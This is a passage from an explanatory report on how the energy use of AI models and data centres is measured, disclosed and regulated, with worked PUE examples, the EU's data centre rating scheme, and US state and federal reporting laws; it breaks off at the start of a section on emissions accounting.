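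The only public figure for OpenAI is Altman's 0.34 Wh for "the average query", which Willison (2025) quotes from a blog post. If "average" means the mean of all queries, this figure is in one way more useful than Google's, because multiplying it by the number of queries gives the total energy. For the billion messages a day that OpenAI reported in late 2024, the total would be 340 MWh a day, a steady load of 14 MW. If Altman meant a typical query, the true load could be several times higher. The figure is plausible, since *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models under efficient conditions, but an auditor would have no stated boundary or method to check it against.

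All three disclosures date from 2025, and the major developers don't seem to have added to them in 2026. The G7's May 2026 overview lists only Google's and Mistral's company reports. Bahi, who began searching in late October, found per-query figures from the same three companies. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another.

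The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, has tried to fill that gap from outside. Its *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models by measuring open models that perform similarly. Its chief executive told Heatmap News that developers who think the estimates are wrong are welcome to prove it with data. The group states its system boundary, which Altman did not do, but its default PUE is 1.45, compared with Google's fleet average of 1.09. For the same server energy, the default gives a total about a third higher than Google's average would.

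### When one prompt is a poor unit

Dividing total energy by the number of prompts works if the prompts use similar amounts of energy. By Bahi's reference values, a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh, an answer from a reasoning model 4.7 Wh and a task for a coding agent 150 Wh. Reasoning models use more energy partly because they generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference*, servers can also process fewer of these long requests at once, so each request accounts for a larger share of the machine's power.

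The agent figure comes from one heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink). His 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh (range 70 to 330 kWh). At the published rates for chat, the same number of prompts would have used 0.3 kWh.

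The token counts in these logs are exact, but the energy has to be estimated because Anthropic doesn't publish energy per token. The logs repeat each reply's usage data on several lines, so adding up every line would have inflated the total about 2.2 times. Results can also differ widely between users. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, applied per-token estimates to his own logs and got 41 Wh for his median session, compared with Hausfather's 600 Wh.

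Tokens are a better unit than prompts, but different kinds of tokens use different amounts of energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites usage data for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context, about 63,000 of them from a cache, and produces 247 tokens. A median chat request has roughly 900 tokens of input and 90 of output. If every token counts equally, the agent's request is 69 times as large as the chat request. Couch's factors are 390 Wh per million tokens of new input, 39 for cache reads and 1,950 for output. By these factors, the agent's request uses about 9 times as much energy as the chat request.

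The energy of a cache read is uncertain, so Hausfather varies it from 1% to 25% of the energy of new input. Over that range, the ratio in the Copilot example runs from 5 to 16. A provider that reported energy per million tokens would therefore need separate values for new input, cached input and output. Otherwise, the average would mostly reflect how many cache reads its customers' agents made.

The same instruction can also take more energy to process late in a session than early, because the context grows. Vartziotis and colleagues found that a coding agent's context grew 5.3-fold over a session, but only 1.4-fold within a task. An agent may also hand work to subagents whose calls don't fully appear in the main record, so a count from that record can be too low.

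Energy per token doesn't account for whether the task succeeded. Suppose one agent uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another uses 150 Wh and succeeds nine times out of ten. The first agent uses less energy per attempt but more per success (200 Wh versus about 167 Wh). *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes this kind of unit and distinguishes it from energy per completed goal, because an agent can finish a task and still get it wrong. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) verifies success with a final check hidden from the agent and counts energy over the whole task, including the time between calls to the model.

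Energy per success is probably the best of these units for choosing between agents in a benchmark. It would be hard to use in a provider's audited report, because the provider usually can't tell whether the customer's code worked. Token counts are already in the provider's billing records, which an auditor can check.

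## Facility energy in the EU: reporting duties and the A-to-G label

The electricity entering a data centre is the closest check on a model's energy use outside the provider's own records. EU law requires operators of larger data centres to measure that energy and report it every year, and from 2027 each of these sites is due to receive a public grade from A to G.

The reporting duty comes from Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in 2023. The European Commission set out the details in its 2024 regulation, which applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power of at least 500 kW. If an H100 chip and its share of the server need 0.91 kW, as in the worked example for training energy (0.7 × 1.3), about 550 chips reach the threshold. Sites that train large models are far above it, and so are many sites that do no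 AI work.

### What operators measure and report

The data centre's operator has to report, even where customers own the servers. Each location needs its own report, and so does each data centre on a shared campus. A report covers one calendar year and is due by 15 May of the next. It describes the building and backup systems and gives figures for energy and water use, waste heat passed on, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Operators don't have to report AI separately from other computing.

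Four indicators follow from these figures. The example is an invented site.

| Indicator | Formula | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ IT energy | 11,500 ÷ 10,000 MWh | 1.15 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water input ÷ IT energy | 1,000 m³ ÷ 10,000 MWh | 0.10 m³ per MWh, or 0.10 litres per kWh |
| Energy reuse factor | Waste heat reused ÷ total energy | 2,300 ÷ 11,500 MWh | 0.20 |
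| Renewable energy factor | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | 9,200 ÷ 11,500 MWh | 0.80 |

Operators measure total energy where each supply enters the site. The total includes fuel for cooling and the output of backup generators as well as grid electricity, so most of it, but not always all, can be checked against the utility's meter.

Operators measure IT energy at the UPS, the battery-backed unit between the grid supply and the servers. A site without a UPS may measure at its distribution units or at another point it specifies. Two such sites could choose different points and report PUE values that aren't comparable.

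### What the public can see

The EU database is public only in aggregate. For each country and for the EU as a whole, it gives the number of reporting data centres, their total IT power, energy and water use, and their average PUE and other indicators. National averages for a type or size of data centre appear only if the group has at least three sites. The regulation sets no such minimum for national totals, so in a country with two reporting sites, each operator could work out the other's energy use by subtracting its own from the total.

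The regulation calculates average PUE by weighting each site's PUE by its total energy, which never gives less than the true combined PUE. Suppose one site uses 12 GWh for 10 GWh of computing (PUE 1.2) and another uses 18 GWh for the same amount (PUE 1.8). Together they use 30 GWh for 20 GWh of computing, a PUE of 1.5, but the weighted average is (12 × 1.2 + 18 × 1.8) ÷ 30 = 1.56. Dividing a country's total energy by its published average therefore tends to underestimate its IT energy.

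The directive supports arguments both for and against keeping the figures for individual sites secret. In its memorandum to the 2024 regulation, the European Commission explained that member states must require data centres to publish information on their energy performance, while the EU database holds that information in aggregated form. The directive also exempts trade secrets from publication. The regulation goes further than a case-by-case exemption by classing every indicator for every individual site as commercially sensitive in advance and requiring the Commission and member states to keep them all confidential.

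One reason to keep a site's installed power, server capacity and data traffic secret is that competitors could use them to work out how fast its business is growing and how much room it has left. That argument is much weaker for PUE, which Google publishes for its own fleet. EU law on access to environmental information also requires authorities to weigh the public interest in disclosure in each case, and a blanket secrecy rule prevents them from doing so.

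The rule applies only to the authorities. Operators must still publish under national law, so a researcher who wants the energy use of one site may be more likely to find it on the operator's website than in the database, unless the operator has claimed a trade secret.

### How many operators have reported

In the first round, in September 2024, operators could leave out figures they couldn't measure for technical reasons and explain why. These could include total energy and IT energy, which are both needed to calculate PUE. For two rounds, colocation operators, who rent out space and power to customers with their own servers, could report server and storage capacity for only part of the floor. Both allowances had expired by the 2026 round.

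Participation has been poor. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, reports that roughly 770 data centres have a duty to report and cites an anonymous Commission official as saying that only half did so this year. An earlier article, Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, reported that around one-third of operators had complete data. The two figures don't establish an improvement, since a filed report can be incomplete. Both are second-hand, and neither measures the accuracy of the submitted data.

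With half the sites missing, the national totals are minimums and the averages may be biased. Operators with a good PUE have more reason to report than those with a bad one, but outsiders can't test whether they have reported more often. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* estimates that EU data centres used 68 TWh of electricity in 2024. Comparing the database's total with that figure gives a rough check on coverage at EU level, but the estimate isn't limited to sites above 500 kW, so the totals wouldn't match even if every operator complied.

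### The rating scheme of September 2026

The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026 as the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It had published drafts in March and July. Between the two drafts, a dispute over how to treat nuclear power delayed the label, *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported in June.

Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but can't amend it. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) gives their scrutiny period as two months. Counted from adoption, that period ended on 21 November, although either institution can normally ask for two more months. The scheme has been adopted, but its entry into force is unconfirmed because it isn't clear whether either institution objected or asked for more time.

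The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), gives an A to data centres with a PUE of up to 1.15, a B up to 1.25 and a C up to 1.35. The law firm Linklaters reports in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) that a PUE above 1.90 is a G and that the July draft left the scales unchanged. For water, an A requires no more than 0.10 litres per kWh of IT energy, and anything above 1.00 is a G. The adopted version may differ from the July draft in its details.

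Under that draft, the database generates the label automatically from the operator's figures. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and each is valid for a year. Smaller data centres and those still under construction may join voluntarily, while defence and civil protection sites are exempt. The labels are public, but Agence Europe reports that the other information operators submit stays confidential, so a reader could see that a site has an A for energy efficiency without necessarily learning how many MWh it used.

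The July draft doesn't require anyone to audit the figures. It mentions partial certification or auditing only as something for the Commission to consider in a review by 31 December 2028. The label meets the first two conditions for an auditable figure quite well, since it makes a definite claim and rests on published rules, but the scheme doesn't require an independent person to check any of it.

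That matters more for a grade than for a confidential entry in a database. Linklaters expects the label to influence access to green finance, public procurement and the valuation of data centres. An operator that narrowly misses a better class would then have a financial reason to measure in its own favour. A lender that offers better terms for an A would be wise to require its own audit in the contract.

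### How the metering point changes the grade

The 2024 regulation has operators measure IT energy at the UPS. The July draft moves the measurement to the racks, which are closer to the servers. If the invented site loses 0.2 GWh between the two points, the figures change as follows:

| IT energy measured at | Total energy | IT energy | PUE | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 11.5 GWh | 10.0 GWh | 1.15 | A |
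| Racks | 11.5 GWh | 9.8 GWh | 1.17 | B |

Moving the IT meter closer to the servers reduces the measured IT energy, the denominator of PUE, but doesn't change the facility's total energy, so PUE gets worse. Linklaters wrongly predicts that measuring at the racks will probably improve PUE values.

Water efficiency has the same denominator, so the site's unchanged water use of 1,000 cubic metres now comes to 0.102 litres per kWh instead of 0.100. The site therefore loses its A for water as well.

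The rack is still the better place to measure IT energy, because fewer losses are counted as IT use there. But figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. A site's PUE could rise from 1.15 under the old rule to 1.17 under the new one without the site becoming less efficient, so anyone comparing the two years needs to know where the meter was.

Another change in the July draft helps the operator by letting it subtract the energy it uses to raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse, for example in a district heating network. If the site subtracted 0.2 GWh, its PUE would be 11.3 ÷ 9.8 = 1.153, still narrowly a B. It would need to subtract 0.23 GWh to regain its A.

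Ordinary meter error can have the same effect. If both energy readings are accurate to within 2%, and the errors are independent, the ratio is accurate to within about 2.8% (√(2² + 2²)). The true value behind a reported PUE of 1.15 could then be anywhere from 1.12 to 1.18, so the site could belong in A or B. A careful auditor would accept an A without reservation only if the reported PUE were about 1.12 or lower.

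### How closely certificates must match consumption

The label also shows where a site's energy comes from. Operators can count renewable electricity they generate on site, electricity from long-term purchase contracts, and guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin certifies that a generator somewhere produced a megawatt-hour from renewable sources, and companies can buy it separately from the electricity.

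The Commission started with strict rules and then relaxed them. Argus Media's *EU draft sets granular GOO rules for data centres* (2026) describes the March draft, under which certificates had to match consumption in the same 15-minute period and come from the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale electricity price. Even then, the rule applied only where such certificates were available. The July draft has two indicators:

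| Indicator in the July draft | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline certificates | A bidding zone connected to the data centre's own | No matching |
| Certificates from new capacity | Stricter indicator, shown separately | Matching required |

CBINEWS's *欧盟放宽数据中心排放评级规则，行业游说似乎比减排更有效* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article relaying *Financial Times* reporting, attributes the wider geographical rule to pressure from data centre operators and technology companies. They had argued that the original rule would raise their costs.

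Mereu, drawing on the news site EUobserver, criticises the adopted scheme for accepting certificates on an annual basis. Suppose the invented site runs at a constant load and buys solar certificates for all 11.5 GWh it consumes in a year. Its renewable energy factor is 100%. But if half of that consumption falls at night, solar plants can have supplied at most 5.75 GWh at the time of use. Other plants, possibly coal or gas, supplied the rest.

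Eurelectric's *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), the electricity industry's response, argues that the law should allow hourly or 15-minute certificates but not require them, because a requirement would shrink the market and make clean energy harder to buy. It also opposes limiting purchases to one bidding zone, because Europe has a single electricity market. These objections concern cost and supply, and on accuracy Eurelectric agrees with the critics that finer time intervals would make the claims more credible.

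Mereu's warning that fossil-fuelled data centres could earn high ratings with certificates seems too broad, at least if the adopted scheme keeps the structure of the July draft. That draft grades only PUE and water efficiency from A to G, and certificates cannot change either. However, a site that runs on coal power at night could still use certificates to display a perfect renewable factor beside its grades, which would be misleading. Company carbon accounts have the same problem when they calculate emissions from certificates rather than from the local grid.

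An auditor can easily check that an operator bought and cancelled its certificates, because registries record them. The renewable factor may well be the best-documented figure on the label, but it may still be a poor guide to which power plants supplied the site.

### Climate, cooling and idle servers

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects to the grades because the same scale applies in Finland and southern Spain (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). Cooling takes more energy in a hot climate, so an equally well-run Spanish site can get a lower grade. The Commission has added a document that puts PUE in the context of local weather, but this document doesn't change the grade.

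According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the aim is to make it easier to compare data centres in the same region. That addresses part of the complaint, but people will still compare an A-rated data centre in Finland with a C-rated one in Spain, even though the international standard for PUE rules out such comparisons.

PUE could be corrected for climate, because operators already report cooling degree days, a measure of how far and for how long outdoor temperatures exceeded 21 °C. A corrected PUE would be a fairer judgement of the operator. But cooling in Spain does take more electricity, and an investor choosing where to build may want a grade that reflects this, based on the uncorrected PUE.

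CCIA Europe also points to a conflict between the two grades. Evaporative cooling uses water to save electricity, so an operator that stops using it to improve its water grade may consume more energy. This conflict exists with or without a label, and separate grades at least let readers see whether an operator has saved water or electricity. The label doesn't prohibit evaporative cooling, so CCIA Europe's claim that the scheme restricts it goes too far.

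CCIA Europe also complains that the scheme's new "low-emission energy factor", which counts nuclear power along with renewables, leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and battery discharge. Leaving out batteries is defensible because they only return electricity that a power plant has already generated, so counting it again would credit it twice. Excluding geothermal energy is much harder to justify. According to Agence Europe's account of the July draft, the 2028 review could add all of these low-emission sources.

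The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, found the simplified label broadly acceptable to operators. But its *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT equipment. This is probably the most serious objection for AI, because most of the energy in an efficient data centre goes to that equipment.

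A site's PUE can get worse when it saves electricity. Suppose the invented site, still metered at the UPS, switches off idle servers that used 0.5 GWh a year, while cooling and losses stay at 1.5 GWh. Its total falls from 11.5 to 11.0 GWh and its IT energy from 10.0 to 9.5 GWh. The PUE rises from 1.15 to 1.16, which lowers the site's label from A to B. In practice the cooling load would also fall somewhat, which would reduce or cancel the effect.

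The Commission's omission is partly excusable, because overhead is easy to define but there is no common unit for the useful work of a building that stores photographs, processes payments and trains language models. Operators do report the capacity of their servers, but this doesn't show how much work the servers did. According to Linklaters, the 2028 review may add performance indicators for IT equipment.

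### A ceiling for the models inside

A regulator who knew a site's exact energy total couldn't divide it among the models running there without server records and an allocation rule. The total also covers a calendar year, while a training run may last three months. A colocation operator may not know what its customers run. A large service also runs one model at many sites, so dividing one site's total correctly would give only part of that model's energy use.

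The total does set an upper limit on the energy that providers can correctly claim to have used at the site. If one provider says its training run used 6 GWh at the servers of the invented site, and another says its chatbot used 5 GWh there in the same year, at least one of them is wrong, because the claims add up to 11 GWh and the meters recorded 10. The 16.9 GWh training run from the worked example couldn't have taken place at this site within a year.

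This test catches only claims that are too high, and a provider that wants to look efficient is more likely to report too little. If the first provider had really used 6 GWh and claimed 2, the sum would be 7 GWh and nothing would look wrong. To detect the underreporting, an auditor would need figures for everything else in the building, including idle machines, and would have to account for the remaining 3 GWh. The test is much stronger at a site that runs only one provider's models, because little else could explain the remainder.

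Outsiders can't do any of this while the totals for single sites remain confidential, but the Commission can, because the 2024 regulation gives it access to every report. Its AI Office can also request a provider's energy figure under the AI Act, so one institution could in principle hold both numbers. It would also need to know where the training took place, but the energy entries on the Model Documentation Form don't include this. The EU database covers only data centres in the EU, so it doesn't help with a model trained in the United States.

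### The consultation on minimum standards

A label lets an inefficient data centre carry on with a G. The Commission is now preparing minimum performance standards, which would set limits that operators have to meet. Mereu lists the proposed thresholds:

| Subject | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Existing data centres | PUE below 1.5 by 2030 |
| New data centres | PUE below 1.3 by design, and below 1.4 within three years of operation |
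| Water | No more than 0.4 m³ per MWh of IT energy by 2030 |
| Renewable energy factor | 100% by 2030 |

These limits aren't especially strict for new buildings. A PUE of 1.3 would earn only a C on the label, and Mereu notes that the Netherlands already requires 1.2 or less. The 100% renewable requirement would be less strict than it looks if annual certificates count towards it, because operators could then meet it without changing when or where they use electricity.

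With binding limits, compliance could depend on where and how energy is measured. A new data centre with a PUE of 1.29, measured at the UPS, would meet the limit of 1.3. If 2% of its IT energy were lost between the UPS and the racks, its PUE measured at the racks would be 1.32, and it would fail. A law of this kind would have to specify the metering point, allow for meter error and appoint someone to check the figures.

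The Commission plans to publish its proposal for the standards in the second quarter of 2027. Mereu expects them to become binding that quarter, but Parliament and the Council would still have to pass the proposal, which usually takes a year or more. The consultancy Viegand Maagøe leads the supporting study, according to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards EU data centres*. The study runs for 24 months from early 2026, so it may not be finished when the proposal comes out. Operators, researchers and the public can comment on the plans until 14 December 2026.

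## Facility energy in the United States: state laws and federal bills

Congress has not passed either of the two bills that would make large data centres across the United States report their energy use, so for now state law determines whether they must report it. By March 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had proposed that data centres report their water use, and in some cases their energy use, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). New Jersey, Pennsylvania and California have since enacted energy reporting laws.

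| | New Jersey | Pennsylvania | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2026 | 27 August | 12 July | 21 September |
| Threshold | None | More than 10 MW | 10 MW or more |
| Recipient | Board of Public Utilities, twice a year | Department of Environmental Protection, once a year | Energy Commission, at least once a year |
| Main energy figures | Total energy, IT energy | Monthly energy by source, hourly use at peak load, forecast for the next year | Monthly energy, maximum load, PUE |
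| Measured or estimated | IT energy measured at the UPS, in the bill as introduced | Estimates for peak load and forecast, no rule for the rest | No rule for operating sites, estimates for planned ones |
| What the public sees | Accounts differ | Statewide trends | Anonymous totals |
| Penalty | None in the bill as introduced | $10,000 a day | None |
| Independent check | None | None among the reporting items | None |

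### New Jersey: total energy and IT energy

New Jersey's law covers even the smallest sites. *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (McKillop and McGowan, 2026) describes only one exclusion, for facilities that a licensed health care provider uses mainly for its own operations. Sites that had run for at least a year had until 27 November to file their first report, and newer ones have until late February 2027. Sites must report for three years from their first report, after which the Board of Public Utilities, the state's energy regulator, decides whether to make the requirement permanent. An earlier bill would have required quarterly reports, but the previous governor returned it to the Senate for reconsideration in October 2025 with the message *Senate Bill No. 4293* (New Jersey Governor's Office, 2025).

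As introduced, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026) would require a site to report only its total energy use, including cooling, and the energy use of its IT equipment. McKillop and McGowan describe the enacted law in the same way. The New Jersey Governor's Office lists "energy used for cooling and information technology equipment" among the contents of the reports, which sounds like a separate figure for cooling. Subtracting IT energy from the total gives a combined figure for cooling, power losses, lighting and everything else. If a site uses 11,500 MWh in total and 10,000 MWh for IT, nobody can tell from the report how much of the remaining 1,500 MWh went to cooling.

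The introduced bill specifies where to meter IT energy, which the other two states do not. Like the EU's 2024 regulation, it uses the output of the UPS, but it lacks the EU's alternative for sites without one. It also defines IT energy as the "combined annual energy consumption" at every UPS, although reports are due every six months. An operator who took this literally might report six months of total energy alongside twelve months of IT energy. The site above would then show 5,750 MWh in total and 10,000 MWh for IT, an impossible PUE of 0.575. The Board would notice that mistake, but it would be much less likely to notice that an operator had metered IT energy at the racks instead of at the UPS.

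Accounts of the law differ on how much the public will see. McKillop and McGowan write that the Board must publish each report within 30 days, including details of electricity contracts. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, reports that the public will get a summary and that one provision limits access under the state's public records law. The introduced bill could support either account. It requires the Board to publish the information but makes information submitted "pursuant to this subsection" confidential unless the Board combines figures from at least five facilities. The quoted phrase could cover every report, or only the extra performance figures that state-subsidized sites must supply. The first reports were due in late November, so the Board's website should show which account is right around the end of December.

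Those extra figures include PUE. If the Board publishes the ordinary reports, keeping PUE confidential achieves very little, because anyone can calculate it by dividing a site's total energy by its IT energy.

Ben Dziobek of the Climate Revolution Action Network, a campaign group, told Nieto-Munoz that companies can report without any independent verification or audit. The Board could still compare a site's reported total with the utility's meter readings, because operators have to name their electric utility, which the Board also regulates. No such outside record exists for the IT figure.

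### Pennsylvania: twelve items and a daily fine

Pennsylvania's reporting requirement is in a budget law, Senate Bill 146, which LegiScan's *PA SB146* (2026) lists as Act 21 of 2026. The first reports are due on 1 July 2027. *State keeps tabs on data centers* (Swift, 2026) gives the threshold as a peak capacity of more than 10 MW, but Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Data Centers* gives it as a peak demand of more than 10 MW. A building equipped to draw 12 MW that never draws more than 8 MW would have to report only under the first description.

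The governor's *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) lists twelve items for the report. Operators must give the previous year's energy use by month and source, natural gas use by month, and a projection for the following year. They must also estimate their average hourly energy use at peak load. The list doesn't specify a measurement method or metering point. It also doesn't include a separate figure for IT equipment, so the state can't calculate a PUE.

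Operators that burn gas to make their own electricity also have to choose what to count as energy consumed. If a site burns gas containing 25,000 MWh of energy and gets 10,000 MWh of electricity from it, the operator could enter either figure. The separate gas figure would help the department work out which one it had received, if it checked.

The operator has to report the parent company of the entity that runs the site "or utilizes at least 50% of the facility's capacity". The department might therefore learn the identity of an AI developer that rents most of a building, but the "or" seems to let the operator name its own parent company and leave out the tenant.

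The public will see much less. The department will publish an annual report on aggregate trends, according to ESG Dive. Pennsylvania House Democrats describe the provision as a "very limited portion" of a bill that would have sent the reports to two agencies for publication. Although the change covers most of the new data centres planned for the state, environmental advocates called it positive but not especially meaningful, Huangpu (2026) reports in *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*.

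PA Chamber (2026), the state's business lobby, opposed the original bill in testimony. It argued that reporting would largely duplicate what companies already publish voluntarily, and that monthly energy and peak-load figures for critical infrastructure raise confidentiality and security risks. The first argument is weak, because a company's sustainability report rarely gives the monthly electricity use of a single building. The second is more serious, but publishing only aggregate trends addresses most of it.

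An operator that doesn't report faces a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year. According to ESG Dive, the fine runs until the operator submits the report. An operator that files a wrong figure on time would therefore avoid this fine, though other laws on false statements to the authorities might apply.

### Two readings of "peak load"

The peak-load item is the estimated average "energy usage per hour during the data center's peak load", in megawatt-hours. Energy per hour is power, so 18 MWh per hour is 18 MW. But an average has to be taken over a period, and the item doesn't define how long the peak lasts.

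In a hypothetical example, two operators have identical buildings and identical electricity use. Each building uses 105,120 MWh in the year, an average of 12 MWh per hour. August is the busiest month, with 10,416 MWh over 744 hours, or 14 MWh per hour. In the busiest hour of the year, each uses 18 MWh.

The first operator takes "peak load" to mean the load in the busiest hour and enters 18 MWh. To the second, one hour seems too short a period to average over, so it uses the busiest month and enters 14 MWh. Both readings are reasonable and both operators reported on time, so neither owes a fine. The first building's reported peak is 29% higher than the second's.

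The department does have a way to test these entries, because the same report contains the monthly totals:

| Entry | What the department could conclude |
|---|---|
| 9 MWh | Wrong on any sensible reading, since the average for the whole year is 12 |
| 14 MWh | Possible, and equal to the August average, which suggests how the operator read the item |
| 18 MWh | Possible, but nothing in the report confirms it |
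| 25 MWh | Wrong if the site can draw only 20 MW, but the twelve items don't include capacity |

It could not tell from the reports that the two buildings are the same. It also could not tell whether the 18 MWh came from a meter or an engineer's guess, because the item asks for an estimate and either would qualify.

The error also affects the statewide figures. If 50 such buildings reported, half under each reading, their entries would add up to 800 MWh per hour. The correct total would be 900 under the first reading and 700 under the second, so the published total would be wrong under either one, and readers who see only that total couldn't correct it.

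Hourly meter data would resolve the matter, and the utility that serves a site of this size will normally have them. The budget law lets the state's Public Utility Commission review contracts that affect forecasts of electricity demand, but the energy reports go to the environmental department. It would be simpler for the department to define the item on its reporting form as the highest use in any clock hour of the year, read from the utility's meter.

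### California: a stronger list, a higher threshold

California asks for "maximum electrical load" for each month, which rules out the second operator's reading but does not specify the averaging interval. If a building draws 17.5 MW for the first 45 minutes of an hour and 19.5 MW for the last 15, an hourly meter records a maximum of 18 MW and a 15-minute meter records 19.5 MW.

The law is Assembly Bill 1577, and GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) reproduces it in full. Besides maximum load, operators must report total energy in kWh, PUE, installed IT capacity, fuel use, cooling degree days and any electricity generated on site. The duty falls on whoever oversees the building's daily operations, whereas California's emissions law, SB 253, applies to companies. AB 1577 exempts publicly owned sites, publicly funded research facilities, and facilities of telecoms and internet providers.

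The law defines PUE as total energy divided by the energy "specifically used by" the IT equipment. Read strictly, this requires metering at the equipment, but the law doesn't name a metering point, so an operator might still measure at the UPS and report a lower PUE. The Energy Commission could fix this without new legislation, because operators must report in the manner it specifies. It could probably define the interval for maximum load the same way.

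Companies that apply for a permit to build a data centre must also give the local authority an estimate of its annual energy use. Comparing these estimates with the later reports would show how reliable the estimates are, but the city or county holds the estimates and the Energy Commission holds the reports.

Legislators narrowed the bill considerably. According to Caltech's compilation, the January version covered sites with at least 500 kW of IT capacity, required monthly reports, and included water use and electricity sources. DLA Piper (2026) still described a 500 kW threshold and monthly reports in May. The final threshold is 10 MW for the whole facility. Under the assumptions in the worked training example, 10 MW corresponds to about 10,000 H100 chips, compared with about 550 for the EU's threshold.

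Smaller sites still face some reporting requirements. California already required owners of commercial buildings of at least 50,000 square feet to report their energy use annually, according to the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's analysis of the bill. The new law adds figures specific to data centres, such as PUE.

The Energy Commission must publish the information every year in anonymous, aggregated form. The California law sets no minimum number of facilities for an aggregate, so the Commission has to choose one. New Jersey's bill required at least five. The California law sets no penalty and no date for the first reports. Other California data centre bills signed in September concern who pays for grid infrastructure and wildfire costs, according to *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs* (Lawrence, 2026).

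### The bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 is the federal proposal aimed specifically at AI. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in the House as H.R. 9183 on 8 June, together with Representative Nanette Barragán, and Senator Ed Markey introduced S. 4727 a day later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) compares it with Markey's bill of 2024:

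| | 2024 bill (S. 3732) | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that choose to | Operators of AI facilities above 50 MW |
| Reports | Voluntary system designed by NIST | Annual report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Penalty | None | Based on size and length of delay, no dollar amount |
| EPA study of AI's impacts | Within two years | Within one year |

The 50 MW threshold is five times California's, but it applies to connected groups of facilities as well as single ones, so a company couldn't avoid it by dividing a 60 MW campus into two connected halves. The EPA would post the reports publicly, except for confidential commercial information, so outsiders might see site-level figures, which Pennsylvania and California plan to publish only in aggregate. How many they saw would depend on how often operators claimed confidentiality and whether the EPA accepted the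 claims.

Under the bill, the EPA would first ask a late operator to correct the problem and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months overdue. The bill provides no extra money, so the agency would have to process and check the reports with its existing budget.

The bill's most useful part for auditing is a consortium that NIST, the federal measurement institute, would convene to develop measurement standards. None of the three state laws provides for one. The reports must cover the "full range of environmental impacts", but that phrase alone doesn't guarantee a figure in MWh. Mistral's life-cycle analysis, for example, gave no MWh figure.

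The bill wouldn't override state law, so a 60 MW site in Pennsylvania would report to both the state and the EPA. The two reports might be based on different definitions of energy use unless the state adopted the federal standards.

Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, followed on 29 October. It would have the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including their owners, energy and water use, and the supply costs that utilities could pass on to other customers. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* that companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day, 100 times Pennsylvania's fine. The fines would also apply to incomplete or misleading reports. To prove that a report was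 misleading, however, the EIA would need a clear definition of the figure, and with Pennsylvania's peak-load wording it could hardly penalise either of the two operators.

The EIA is a natural choice because it already runs national energy surveys. Every year it asks utilities how much electricity they sell to broad groups such as households, businesses and industry, and every few years it surveys a sample of commercial buildings. Neither survey produces an annual figure for each data centre. Under Vindman's bill, the agency could collect those figures from operators and compare them with the electricity that utilities delivered, though a site with its own power plant would need a separate check.

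Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on one of the committees that received H.R. 9183. So far Congress has paid more attention to electricity costs than to energy reporting. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

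## From electricity to emissions: company accounts and their assurance

Data centre laws mostly require energy figures in MWh. Company climate reports convert that energy into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by multiplying electricity use by an emission factor, the amount of greenhouse gas released per kWh. The choice of factor can affect the result more than the quality of the meters does. Depending on the factor, a company can report the same 10,000 MWh as 3,500 tonnes or as zero and follow the rules in both cases.

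Most companies take those rules from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a standard-setting body. Its standards are voluntary, but many reporting laws now refer to them.

### Where an AI developer's electricity appears

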